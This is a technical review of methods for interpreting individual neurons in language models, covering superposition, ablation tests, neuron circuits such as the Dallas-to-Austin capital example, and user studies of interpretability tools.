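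The experiment with curves is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. Anthropic's researchers argued that superposition can arise when the features useful to a model are sparse, meaning each is rarely present. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so storing them in overlapping directions would cause constant interference. A layer that detects rare objects would be a harder test.

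Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata found that modern architectural improvements made 99 to 100 per cent of the layer's neurons easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. This is good evidence that the original neurons were hard to interpret because of that network's design. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle a huge number of rare names, phrases and facts, the conditions in which superposition should be most useful.

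It is also hard to decide what counts as related. 雷峰网 illustrates recursive generalization with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers, extends to yellow things and round things, then to a dog in a field of flowers, and finally to broccoli. If colour, shape and shared surroundings all count as links, a determined analyst could connect almost anything. One remedy is to pair one neuron's main job with an offshoot from another and see whether judges can tell these false pairs from real ones. Another is to follow the neuron through training, since a neuron that generalized from "diy" to "do it yourself" should respond to "diy" first. Cammarata has watched neurons grow in this way and reports seeing the pattern in every case examined.

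Other researchers still explain polysemantic neurons by superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes them to superposition and other limits on how networks represent concepts. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, write that each neuron activation contributes to several features of the computation, and that these contributions depend on context. This is hard to reconcile with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, unless most of those features are closely related.

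Turner and colleagues also describe a problem that would remain even if every unit had a single clear meaning. All units communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons but only 4,096 residual stream dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so many of the neurons' output vectors must overlap. Two neurons that never fire on the same text can therefore appear strongly connected from the weights alone. Because of this superposition, connections between neurons could be misleading even if Cammarata's argument about what individual neurons detect is entirely correct.

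### Modes and the tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

In the companion paper, published in November 2026, Tigges and colleagues ask how many functions a neuron serves rather than whether it has one meaning. They point out that inputs that seem unrelated may share something that becomes clear only when one understands the computation they support. They reasoned that neurons would be hopeless as units of analysis if they rarely had identifiable functions by themselves, if no short description could cover their strongest activations, or if descriptions couldn't predict when they fired. They tested all three possibilities.

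Tigges and colleagues began by removing weak activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, the model's router selects groups of neurons, called experts, for each token, and the selected experts have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9 per cent. A rise of that size from a loss of 2, for example, would take it to 2.058 and lower the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent.

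An analyst can therefore usually focus on strong activations in this model, but an average over all tokens can hide exceptions. The OLMo-7B neuron that promotes "again" does so mainly through modest positive activations. Removing them would hardly change the model's average loss, but it would eliminate the neuron's most informative behaviour.

To find a neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later neurons used its output. They call these connections a subcircuit. They then clustered the subcircuits from different firings, and each cluster is a mode. In simpler terms, testingthewaters describes the result as naming the contexts in which a neuron fires and giving a reason for each.

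Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for an overwhelming share of their causal effect. Neurons with several important modes had only a few. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they claim that a neuron's important firings serve a small number of functions, which a short description can cover.

The number of modes still depends on how the clustering weights neurons. A subcircuit includes both the earlier neurons that cause a firing and the later neurons it affects. In the invented example, astronomy neurons would drive the firings about planets and chemistry neurons would drive those about thermometers, although both kinds of firing promote "Mercury". Clustering that gives a lot of weight to the earlier neurons will find separate modes for planets and thermometers, but it may find only one mode if it gives more weight to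 the later neurons.

A clustering program might also find a small number of modes even in a meaningless direction, so Tigges and colleagues include baselines made from random directions. These baselines are especially important because annotators had found patterns in random directions of BERT as often as in its neurons. Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are atomic units of computation, a claim that requires neurons to do better than random mixtures of neurons.

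In the last group of tests, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which other models then had to use. These tests produced the 95 per cent accuracy at predicting firing, with random text as the comparison.

A stricter test measured whether a description could stand in for the neuron. Switching off a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. The researchers put back activations that a model had simulated from the description, and for strong activations this undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.08 of that, simulated activations would undo about 0.058, or 58 per cent of the total damage. The test is still more convincing than a correlation because it gives most weight to the activations that affect predictions.

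DeepTech深科技 reports another test from Cammarata's essay, which used 200 randomly chosen neurons. Agents used each neuron's description to write texts that should activate it and texts of similar meaning that should not. For the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76 per cent of the texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 per cent of the others. With equal numbers of both, this would correspond to about 82 per cent accuracy. This result is lower than 95 per cent but more informative for an analyst, because the negative examples were close in meaning to the positive ones.

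### How many neurons the model needs

Tigges and colleagues' figures on weak activations come from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. For each model, inneratom-ai found the share of neurons it had to keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent.

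In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
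| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on which neurons are counted. Besides the experts that the router selects, this model has a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and didn't include it in their percentage. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the same limit.

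These results correct the idea that only a handful of neurons matter on each token. A prompt view that lists 50 neurons would show less than 0.02 per cent of the 286,000 that the largest Gemma 3 model needs. But the results don't measure how many jobs each neuron has. All 286,000 could each have a single clear function, and a model that needed only ten neurons per token could use each for five unrelated things. The post's title, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, therefore goes further than its data. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent figure directly in a labelling study.

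A small number of neurons may still be enough to explain a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement with only about a hundred neurons. Shilov and colleagues measured how often this happens in Llama-3.1-8B by searching for recurring groups of up to 128 neurons. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, at least one group could account for the contribution of at least one layer. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent for at least four layers and 3.3 per cent for at least twelve. They suggest that on the other prompts, either the computation doesn't depend on a small number of neurons or their method failed to find the right group.

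It is also unclear how far results from mixture-of-experts models apply to dense ones. Cammarata found the two roughly similar. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) tested how well a few neurons could identify a concept in each type of model, and found that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models. The difference grew as the router sent each token to a smaller share of the experts. In the two mixture-of-experts models that inneratom-ai checked, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens. The neurons of a dense model such as Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be harder to describe than those of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

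### Strong activations and combinations of neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides direct evidence of the activation threshold's effect. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP layer using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper treats each pole of a neuron as a separate unit and tests whether a judge can tell one unit's activating texts from another's.

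When Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the top activations in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When they used texts from the whole activation range, neurons did noticeably worse. The weaker activations formed several clusters, each coherent by itself. An analyst who looks only at the top activations could therefore conclude that a neuron has one job, when sampling more widely could suggest several. Shabalin and Piotrowski used automated judges throughout, so it is unclear whether people would separate the clusters in the same way.

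Their other experiments support the use of neurons as units. Many transcoder features matched a single neuron in both what they respond to and what they add to the residual stream. In the later layers of the models they tested, these features typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. They were also more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random starting point. With 256,000 features, about 20,400 reappeared, and 12,600 of these matched neurons. Increasing the transcoder to a million features raised the number that reappeared only to 22,000, which is close to the layer's 20,480 poles.

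Matching features fired only about a third as often as their neurons, so learned features may look cleaner partly because they don't fire on many inputs that activate the neuron only weakly. If so, an analyst could get some of the same benefit by setting a threshold on the neuron's activation, without training another network.

Some concepts did not have a neuron of their own. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three active neurons in layer 22, all polysemantic. The transcoder had features specifically for red, each of which combined two to four neurons. In a hypothetical example, one neuron might respond to red and wine, another to red and anger, and a third to red and traffic signs. Only red would activate all three. An analyst who read the neurons' descriptions one at a time could miss that the model was using the concept of red.

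Two-word phrases were even harder to find in single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 phrases and chose the unit that best detected each one. For 75.6 per cent of phrases, the transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase. The figure was close to zero for neurons in dense models but reached 20.1 per cent in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4. They are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases as separate concepts or the transcoder introduces them. They also found few transcoder features that matched neurons in early layers, possibly because neurons there are more polysemantic.

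### Disagreements about facts and about counting

Some of the apparent conflict comes from different counting rules. Shabalin and Piotrowski call neurons polysemantic over their whole range but fairly monosemantic at their highest activations, and Cammarata also finds that weaker activations include responses to additional things. The "John" neuron has two triggers and one output, so it can count as evidence for one job or several. The 7.8, 12 and 18 per cent figures for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B differ because of different decisions about the shared expert.

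The breadth of a concept is also partly a matter of convention. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which one person might count as one concept and another as two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a network may use coherent concepts that people have no word for. A neuron could therefore have one job even if human judges place it among the 2 to 4 per cent not yet understood.

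Researchers can test whether neurons combine related or arbitrary things, because Cammarata and the supporters of superposition make different predictions about how a neuron changes during training and whether blind judges can tell real combinations from shuffled ones. Researchers can also test whether descriptions work as well in dense models as in mixture-of-experts models, and how often a concept requires several neurons. The "red" example is good evidence that some concepts do, but it is only one example.

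Some critics are more concerned about the essay's implications than about the percentage. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article based on *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure could be right even if 90 per cent of poles have one main job, because knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much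 combinations of neurons matter.

An analyst who reports that a neuron has one job should state the pole, the lowest activation considered, the texts searched, and whether the grouping used inputs or effects. To explain a single puzzling answer, the analyst usually only needs to find out which job the neuron was doing at that moment. They can look for exemplars with a similar activation and check in which ones the neuron promotes the same words as in the prompt. If there are none, the neuron may have a rare mode that its description leaves out, like the tornado mode of the Colorado neuron.

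## Testing a reading by switching neurons off and tracing groups

Exemplars, output words and descriptions suggest what a neuron is doing on a prompt, but they don't show that the model's answer depends on the neuron. An analyst can test this by ablating the neuron, which means fixing its activation at zero or another neutral value, and seeing what changes.

### A prediction, an ablation and some controls

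Before switching off the neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John", the analyst should write down what should happen if the reading is correct. "John" should become less likely after questions about the author of the fourth Gospel, while "Paul" should stay about as likely after questions about the author of Romans. If both names become less likely, the ablation has damaged something more general than the promotion of "John". The prediction should include a rough size, such as a fall of at least 0.1 in log-probability, because almost any ablation changes something slightly.

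The analyst then ablates other neurons for comparison. Neurons drawn at random from the whole model are a weak control, because most are barely active on a given prompt and removing them would have little effect whatever they represent. Better controls come from the same layer and add vectors of similar length on the same tokens. With 20 such controls, if the "John" neuron were no different from them, it would have the largest effect of the 21 neurons only about one time in 21.

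The last step is to repeat the test on prompts not used to form the idea. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) did all of this unusually carefully in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, although they changed directions in the residual stream rather than single neurons. They studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. One such error turned a determinant of 83 into 323. They used 1,000 solutions to find where five models commit to the sign and to build a direction for it. They fixed their predictions and pass marks before scoring another 2,253 solutions, and reported all 29 checks, including the six that failed.

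In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the direction turned a wrong minus into a plus in 13 of 14 new calculus errors. Subtracting matched random directions had no effect, and neither did the same intervention in control layers. Agarwal and colleagues also tested correct answers, which was the most informative check because the intervention would have looked like a repair if they had tested only the errors. The subtraction spoiled solutions in which minus was right, but none of the 72 in which plus was right, so the direction pushes the model towards minus whether or not minus is correct.

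### Zero or the average

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, which removes everything the neuron adds to the residual stream. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of texts, which removes only the difference between its activation on the prompt and that average. If an always-active neuron averages 3 and reaches 3.2 on the prompt, zero ablation lowers it by 3.2 and mean ablation by 0.2. The rest of the model was trained with this neuron always near 3, so zeroing it may disrupt computations unrelated to the prompt. Arora and colleagues note this drawback and use mean ablation for their main tests.

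Zero isn't always neutral either. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 after singular subjects and 0 after plural ones. Zeroing it after a singular subject replaces "singular" with "plural" instead of removing the information about number. The average over an equal mix of sentences is 5, which favours neither form, though the neuron may never have that value in real text. An average over mostly plural sentences would be close to zero again.

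For a neuron that rarely fires, the average activation is near zero, so setting it to zero or to its average makes little difference. If the two methods give different results for a neuron, the analyst should check its usual range of activation before drawing a conclusion from either.

### When switching off a neuron changes nothing

The model's answer often stays the same under both methods. Another neuron may do the same work, as in the group that promotes vowels after "an", or the model may reach a fact by several paths. Later layers can also counteract a change. In Qwen-2.5-72B, Agarwal and colleagues found two late layers that push the output towards minus on every problem, and a layer between them that counters this when the model is about to write plus.

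Their results for Phi-4 show extensive redundancy. The decision about the sign appeared as clearly and as late as in the other models, but the subtraction that worked in Llama changed almost nothing. About 15 layers contributed to the sign, and the chosen sign typically led the other by 17.8 logits, which makes it more than 50 million times as likely. An intervention could remove half of that lead without changing any answers.

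An ablation that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no role. Measuring the change in log-probability will reveal effects too small to change the answer, and ablating several related neurons together will reveal some effects that they share. But removing hundreds of neurons may change an answer by damaging the model in general, so the analyst should also check the model's predictions on unrelated text.

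### Bible verses and the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce investigated the error with Monitor and tested whether neurons associated with Bible verses contribute to it. These neurons could plausibly contribute because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Transluce gave the model 1,280 number comparisons and zeroed groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions.

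| Neurons set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 random neurons | 54 to 57% |
| 500 best matches for "Bible verses" | 76% |
| Neurons for three concepts combined | 79% (Transluce's table) or 77% (its text) |

With 1,280 comparisons, chance alone typically moves a score near 55 per cent by about 1.4 percentage points. The random groups' scores were within or close to that range of the starting score, whereas the Bible group added 21 points, or about 270 correct answers. The extra concepts added so little that their benefit is uncertain. Zeroing neurons whose descriptions matched "climbing" made no difference. These neurons are a better control than random ones because they were found by the same kind of search and climbing is just as plausible a cause of the wrong answers, since American climbers grade a 5.11 route as harder than a 5.8.

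The experiment is good evidence that the 500 neurons together were making the model worse at these comparisons, but it doesn't establish how. They may have led the model to order the numbers as if they were verses. Or they may have fired because of superposition, as Choi and colleagues suggested for "bible" neurons on unrelated prompts, and interfered with the arithmetic without representing verses. A question such as "Which verse comes later, 9:8 or 9:11?" could help distinguish these explanations. Zeroing the neurons should make the model worse at this question if they supply the ordering of verses, but not if they only interfere with arithmetic.

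Overfitting is also a risk, because someone who tries many concepts on the same comparisons and keeps the best one will overstate its effect. Chance variation in the scores could account for a few points of improvement but not 21. A shift in which kind of number the model tends to choose is harder to rule out. If the number with fewer decimal places were larger in three-quarters of the comparisons, a model that always chose it would score 75 per cent without comparing anything. Separate scores for each type of comparison would reveal this, and a test on new numbers would show whether the choice of neurons works beyond the original comparisons.

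The result also doesn't show what any particular neuron in the group contributed. Ten of the 500 could account for the whole improvement, while others did nothing or even helped the model answer correctly. An analyst could zero random halves of the group and see which neurons are in the halves that improve the answers most when zeroed. The description search found a useful group, but the descriptions of the responsible neurons might still misstate what those neurons were doing on these prompts.

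Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same question in the same model and found a cause in attention. The paper reports that the model always answered incorrectly when the prompt used a "Q:" and "A:" format, but always answered correctly when the prompt ended in "Answer:". Copying layer 10's attention output from the successful format into the failing one corrected the answer, while copying that layer's MLP output did not. Copying the whole layer produced gibberish, so a disrupted answer doesn't always show which component caused an error.

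Sandoval ran 1,000 trials per format at temperature zero, where the model picks its most likely token each time, so repeated trials are nearly identical and the evidence is narrower than it may appear. Of five pairs of numbers, two produced the error in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked on one. The finding is compatible with Transluce's, since layer 10's attention could influence neurons in later layers, including some of the Bible neurons. But an analyst who explains this error by neurons alone should at least repeat the ablation in several prompt formats.

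### From groups to circuits

The Bible experiment switches 500 neurons together. A circuit also describes which neurons influence which others. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues published a method for tracing such circuits directly in neurons, and they presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML later that year.

Their method starts from an output, such as the difference between the logits of "has" and "have". It calculates an attribution for every neuron at every token and keeps the neuron-token pairs with the highest values, so the same neuron at two tokens counts as two members of the circuit. They tried two ways of calculating the attributions, integrated gradients and RelP.

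RelP includes a correction for gated neurons, which the invented neuron from the start of this report can illustrate. At "Boston", its gate sum was 4, its up sum was 2, and its activation was 7.86. RelP holds SiLU's scaling factor constant, so if the input grew by 1 per cent, both sums would grow by 1 per cent and their product by about 2 per cent. Multiplying the gradient by the input would therefore attribute 15.72 to the input, twice the real activation. RelP halves this so that the contributions add up to 7.86. Without the correction, an attribution would double each time its path passed through a gated layer.

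The method then estimates the weight of each arrow between neurons. It calculates the share of the later neuron's activation that comes directly from the earlier one and multiplies this by the later neuron's attribution. If one neuron directly supplies 30 per cent of another's activation, and the second has an attribution of 2, the arrow between them gets a weight of 0.6.

Attribution only proposes a circuit. To test it, Arora and colleagues return to the unmodified model and use mean ablation in two ways. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit's neurons keep their own activations. Completeness measures how much survives when those neurons are ablated and all the others keep theirs. Here is an invented example in which the behaviour is the lead of "has" over "have":

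| Neurons that keep their activations | Lead in logits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 1 |
| Only the circuit | 3.65 | Faithfulness: (3.65 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.9 |
| All except the circuit | 0.85 | Completeness: (0.85 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 0.1 |
| None | 0.5 | 0 |

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Both tests are necessary because a model might have two copies of a mechanism. A circuit containing only one copy might then be perfectly faithful, but removing that circuit would change little.

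### Neurons and SAE features as units

The main experiments used four kinds of sentence that test subject–verb agreement, such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". For each kind, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to select neurons in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested those neurons on 40 new pairs. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. For a five-word sentence, the method selects from more than 2 million combinations of neuron and token.

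Researchers previously found that circuits made of SAE features were far smaller than circuits made of neurons. This was partly because they used "neuron" to mean one of the 4,096 entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Each entry is a sum of contributions from the layer's neurons and, like the entries of BERT's final vector, has no nonlinear function of its own. Circuits made from these entries were about 100 times as large as circuits made from the neurons themselves.

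Changing the unit closed most of the gap with SAE features, and replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the rest. The researchers found a similar pattern in two Gemma 2 models, including one for which they tested SAEs of two sizes. Neurons also performed well without matched pairs of sentences, which analysts rarely have for a real problem.

Because the neuron circuits were as small as the SAE circuits, analysts have good reason to try neurons first and avoid an SAE's extra training and unexplained remainder. In the evaluation, an SAE circuit could include this remainder if its attribution was high enough.

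Still, the comparison counts units and doesn't measure how easily people understand them. One neuron in the agreement circuit, number 4,140 in layer 17, fires on plural nouns in several languages, according to the researchers' reading of its exemplars. Its automated description is about words for qualities or categories. An analyst who relied on that description would have a compact circuit but wouldn't know why this neuron was in it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) makes a first attempt at comparing finished diagrams built from neurons with those built from transcoder features, but only for questions about capitals.

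### From Dallas to Austin

The clearest worked example is a circuit for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin without writing "Texas". Arora and colleagues traced the five most likely next tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept each neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5 per cent of those tokens' total logits, which left 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand.

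| Group | Neurons | Layers | Role in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Recognises the city |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | Represents states |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Represents capitals |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Supplies the unspoken step |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Favours a capital city as the answer |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Promotes "Austin" |

The roles are partly a matter of interpretation. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is associated with words ending in "un". The groups make sense because of their place in this circuit, and an analyst could not have worked them out from those two descriptions.

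The interventions mostly support the interpretation. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen number changed the model's most likely answer for every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. The interpretation predicts this specific change, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce. The test was flexible, however, because the researchers could choose a different multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, and large negative multipliers push neurons far towards the opposite pole.

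Neuron 8,079 in layer 23, whose negative pole is described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, had a strong effect by itself. In most of 50 questions about different cities, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Neurons are often but not always redundant, so the highest-ranked neuron is worth testing alone before testing groups.

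Selecting 23 neurons by hand also makes it easier to find the expected steps, since the researchers knew from earlier work on other models which ones to look for. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by automating the grouping. For each neuron, the program measures which input tokens its activation depends on and which outputs it promotes or suppresses. It groups two neurons only if they are similar in both respects, using the harmonic mean of the two similarities. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This separates neurons that have the same trigger but opposite effects, which would cancel out if an analyst ablated the neurons together.

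The program sorted the neurons from all the capital questions into 64 groups, a number the researchers chose, and language models wrote the labels. The researchers then set each group's activations to zero on the Dallas question.

| Group set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin (96.5%) |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas (93.4%) |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin (52.7%), Oklahoma (22.1%) |
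| A group that suppresses southern capitals | Austin (98.4%) |

These results are more convincing than the earlier ones because every group gets the same treatment and people didn't choose its members. "Oklahoma" is probably the start of Oklahoma City, the capital of a neighboring state, as one would expect if the model had lost information about the state but not about the task. Removing most of the other groups had little effect on the top answers. A group's label may be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on that group.

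### Reading a circuit diagram

A list of top activations for the Dallas question might include neurons for Texas and neurons for Austin, but it wouldn't show whether the Texas neurons activate the Austin neurons or both respond to "Dallas". A circuit diagram shows hypothesized connections between neurons, and the analyst can test this one by suppressing the Texas neurons and checking whether the Austin neurons become less active. A diagram can also show which neurons make the model's answer less likely, while the list doesn't separate them from neurons that make it more likely.

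The diagram can't show everything that matters. When Arora and colleagues tested arrows in the agreement circuits, they started with the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 arrows to preserve just over 80 per cent of the behaviour. The published ADAG diagram for Dallas has 50 arrows between groups and is readable because it leaves out nearly all the connections, so a missing arrow isn't evidence that two neurons are unrelated.

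A more basic omission is that the method doesn't explain attention. It treats each token's attention pattern as fixed, so a diagram can show that information from "Dallas" reached a later neuron but not why the model attended to "Dallas". If Sandoval is right about layer 10, the explanation of the 9.11 error begins with attention, and a neuron circuit would show only the later effects.

The analyst also has to understand the neurons in the circuit, and the words around a firing are often not enough. In a random sample of neurons from each layer, Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, activations depended more on tokens further back. In early layers, the neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was often at an earlier position in the text. A diagram that shows a neuron beside a short excerpt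 can therefore omit both the text that activated the neuron and the prediction it influenced.

A language model and a human expert each described eight groups that people had assembled for the Texas circuit. The model's descriptions predicted which input tokens mattered about as well as the expert's (average scores of 0.77 and 0.78) and predicted effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65). As with single neurons, these scores don't measure whether the descriptions would help a person understand the circuit better.

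Transluce developed both the descriptions and the circuit methods, but has since become more cautious about them. In October 2026, one of its researchers wrote that better neuron descriptions and sparse neuron circuits were still not enough to explain complex behaviours. The published experiments are consistent with that assessment, because verb agreement and state capitals are tasks with one-token answers and intermediate steps that researchers could name in advance. An analyst who wants to know why a model gave bad advice over several paragraphs has to choose which token to trace, and may not know what the steps should look like. Arora and colleagues mention another approach, training language models to translate internal vectors directly into ordinary language. The analyst would have to test those translations too, by changing the vectors and checking whether the model's behaviour changes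 as predicted.

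## Measuring whether analysts understand more

To find out whether a display helps analysts understand a model better, researchers have to test the people who use it. It isn't enough to show that a neuron's description predicts its activations or that switching the neuron off changes an answer. An analyst could still misread the display, trust a wrong description, or learn nothing that wasn't already clear from the prompt and answer.

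### Expert reviews, usability tests and case studies

Woodman and colleagues had two experts review NeuronautLLM as a tool for practical interpretation, and they interviewed five language model experts and ran usability tests with them. They also wrote the two case studies on reasoning and social bias. They conclude that the interviews and tests showed "exceptional usability" and that the system is ready for real-world use.

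Five testers are enough to find many of an interface's faults but too few to measure understanding. If a confusing control troubles 30 per cent of users, the chance that it troubles at least one of five testers is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. But if each tester had to choose which of two new sentences would activate a neuron, and all five guessed, at least four would still choose correctly 19 per cent of the time.

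Having more testers rate the interface wouldn't solve the problem, because people can find a display clear and persuasive even when its content is wrong. Annotators saw patterns even in random directions of BERT, so a well-designed display of random directions might get excellent ratings.

Li and colleagues had a more ambitious goal for ConceptViz, to help researchers build more accurate mental models of SAE features. They designed it for experts, whose needs they identified from earlier research and existing tools. Based on two usage scenarios and a user study, they conclude that ConceptViz is effective and usable, and that it streamlines discovering and validating concepts. Saving experts time is useful because reviewing hundreds of exemplars by hand is slow. But a faster tool can also lead people to a wrong interpretation faster, so testing their mental models requires questions with right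 and wrong answers.

ConceptViz would suit such a test well. When users try a feature on new text, a researcher could hide the activations, ask users to predict them, and count the correct predictions. The researcher could test steering the same way, by asking users to predict how it will change the model's writing before they see the result.

The usage scenarios show what a user can do with the tool, such as discover the second meaning of the "plant" feature. However, the people who write such scenarios know the tool well and choose which examples to publish. A reader can't tell how many other searches ended in a mistake, or whether the user would have found the second meaning just as quickly by testing a few sentences without the map and charts. The same applies to NeuronautLLM's case studies and to the example of the Monitor user who connected a miscounted "berry" with rupees.

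### An experiment with 481 people

Researchers have tested understanding more directly with image models. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. In three online experiments, 481 participants gave 16,835 responses. The learned directions play the same role as SAE features but come from a different method.

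In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a neuron or direction, and nine contrasting images on the left. The participant had to choose which of two more images, shown in the middle, shared a visual pattern with the images on the right. Someone who saw no pattern would be right half the time by guessing, so the share of correct choices measures how well people can recognise the pattern and apply it to a new image.

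Each participant saw either neurons or learned directions, but not both, and completed nine practice trials followed by 40 real ones, each for a different unit. Colin and colleagues tested 80 neurons per network, from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 layers of VGG16, and made ten sets of images for each so that the results wouldn't depend on a single selection. Each neuron or direction received about 35 responses per experiment on average. With so few responses, a single unit's score typically varies by about 8 percentage points by chance, but the average over 80 units is much more precise.

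To find a direction to compare with each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the whole layer's activations on them. This method approximates the activations on each image as a sum of a few patterns in positive amounts. It produced ten patterns, and the researchers kept the one that was strongest on the most images.

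People recognised the patterns in the learned directions more reliably than those in the neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues also found a flaw, which they call a semantic confound, in earlier versions of the test and added a control to reduce it. If the images on the right all show animals and those on the left all show buildings, a participant can choose the animal without noticing which visual pattern activates the unit. Similarly, if a neuron's text exemplars are all about cooking, a reader can pick out another recipe without knowing whether the neuron responds to recipes, imperatives or units of measurement.

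The choice between neurons and directions even changed which network looked easier to understand. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when people saw learned directions, but this difference was hidden when they saw neurons. Colin and colleagues explain this by measuring how closely each direction d matches a single neuron in a layer of p neurons:

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1).

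Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries, which are never negative, and ‖d‖₂ is its length. In a layer of four neurons, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) has an alignment of 1 because it uses only one neuron. The direction (1, 1, 0, 0) has an alignment of 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1), which uses all four neurons equally, has an alignment of 0. ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, and the researchers conclude that ResNet50 has more superposition. The measure alone doesn't establish this, because a network can also spread concepts over several neurons without superposition. Either way, a study that shows people only neurons can underrate a model whose concepts are spread over several of them.

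These experiments apply only partly to neuron displays in language models, in part because each learned direction was the most common of ten patterns within a neuron's top images and may cover only some of what the neuron responds to. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would do badly in this test, while a direction for cats alone would do well. But that direction would not explain why the neuron fires on cars, so an analyst explaining the neuron's activation would still need both patterns. A display could get some of the same benefit by sorting a neuron's exemplars into groups, as Tigges and colleagues do with modes.

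Both networks are also older designs. Judging by Cammarata's results with a modernised InceptionV1, the gap might be smaller in a newer model. However, people can take in nine pictures at a glance but need time to read nine text excerpts, and what the excerpts have in common may be a word that comes after the neuron fires. It is hard to predict whether neurons would do better or worse with text.

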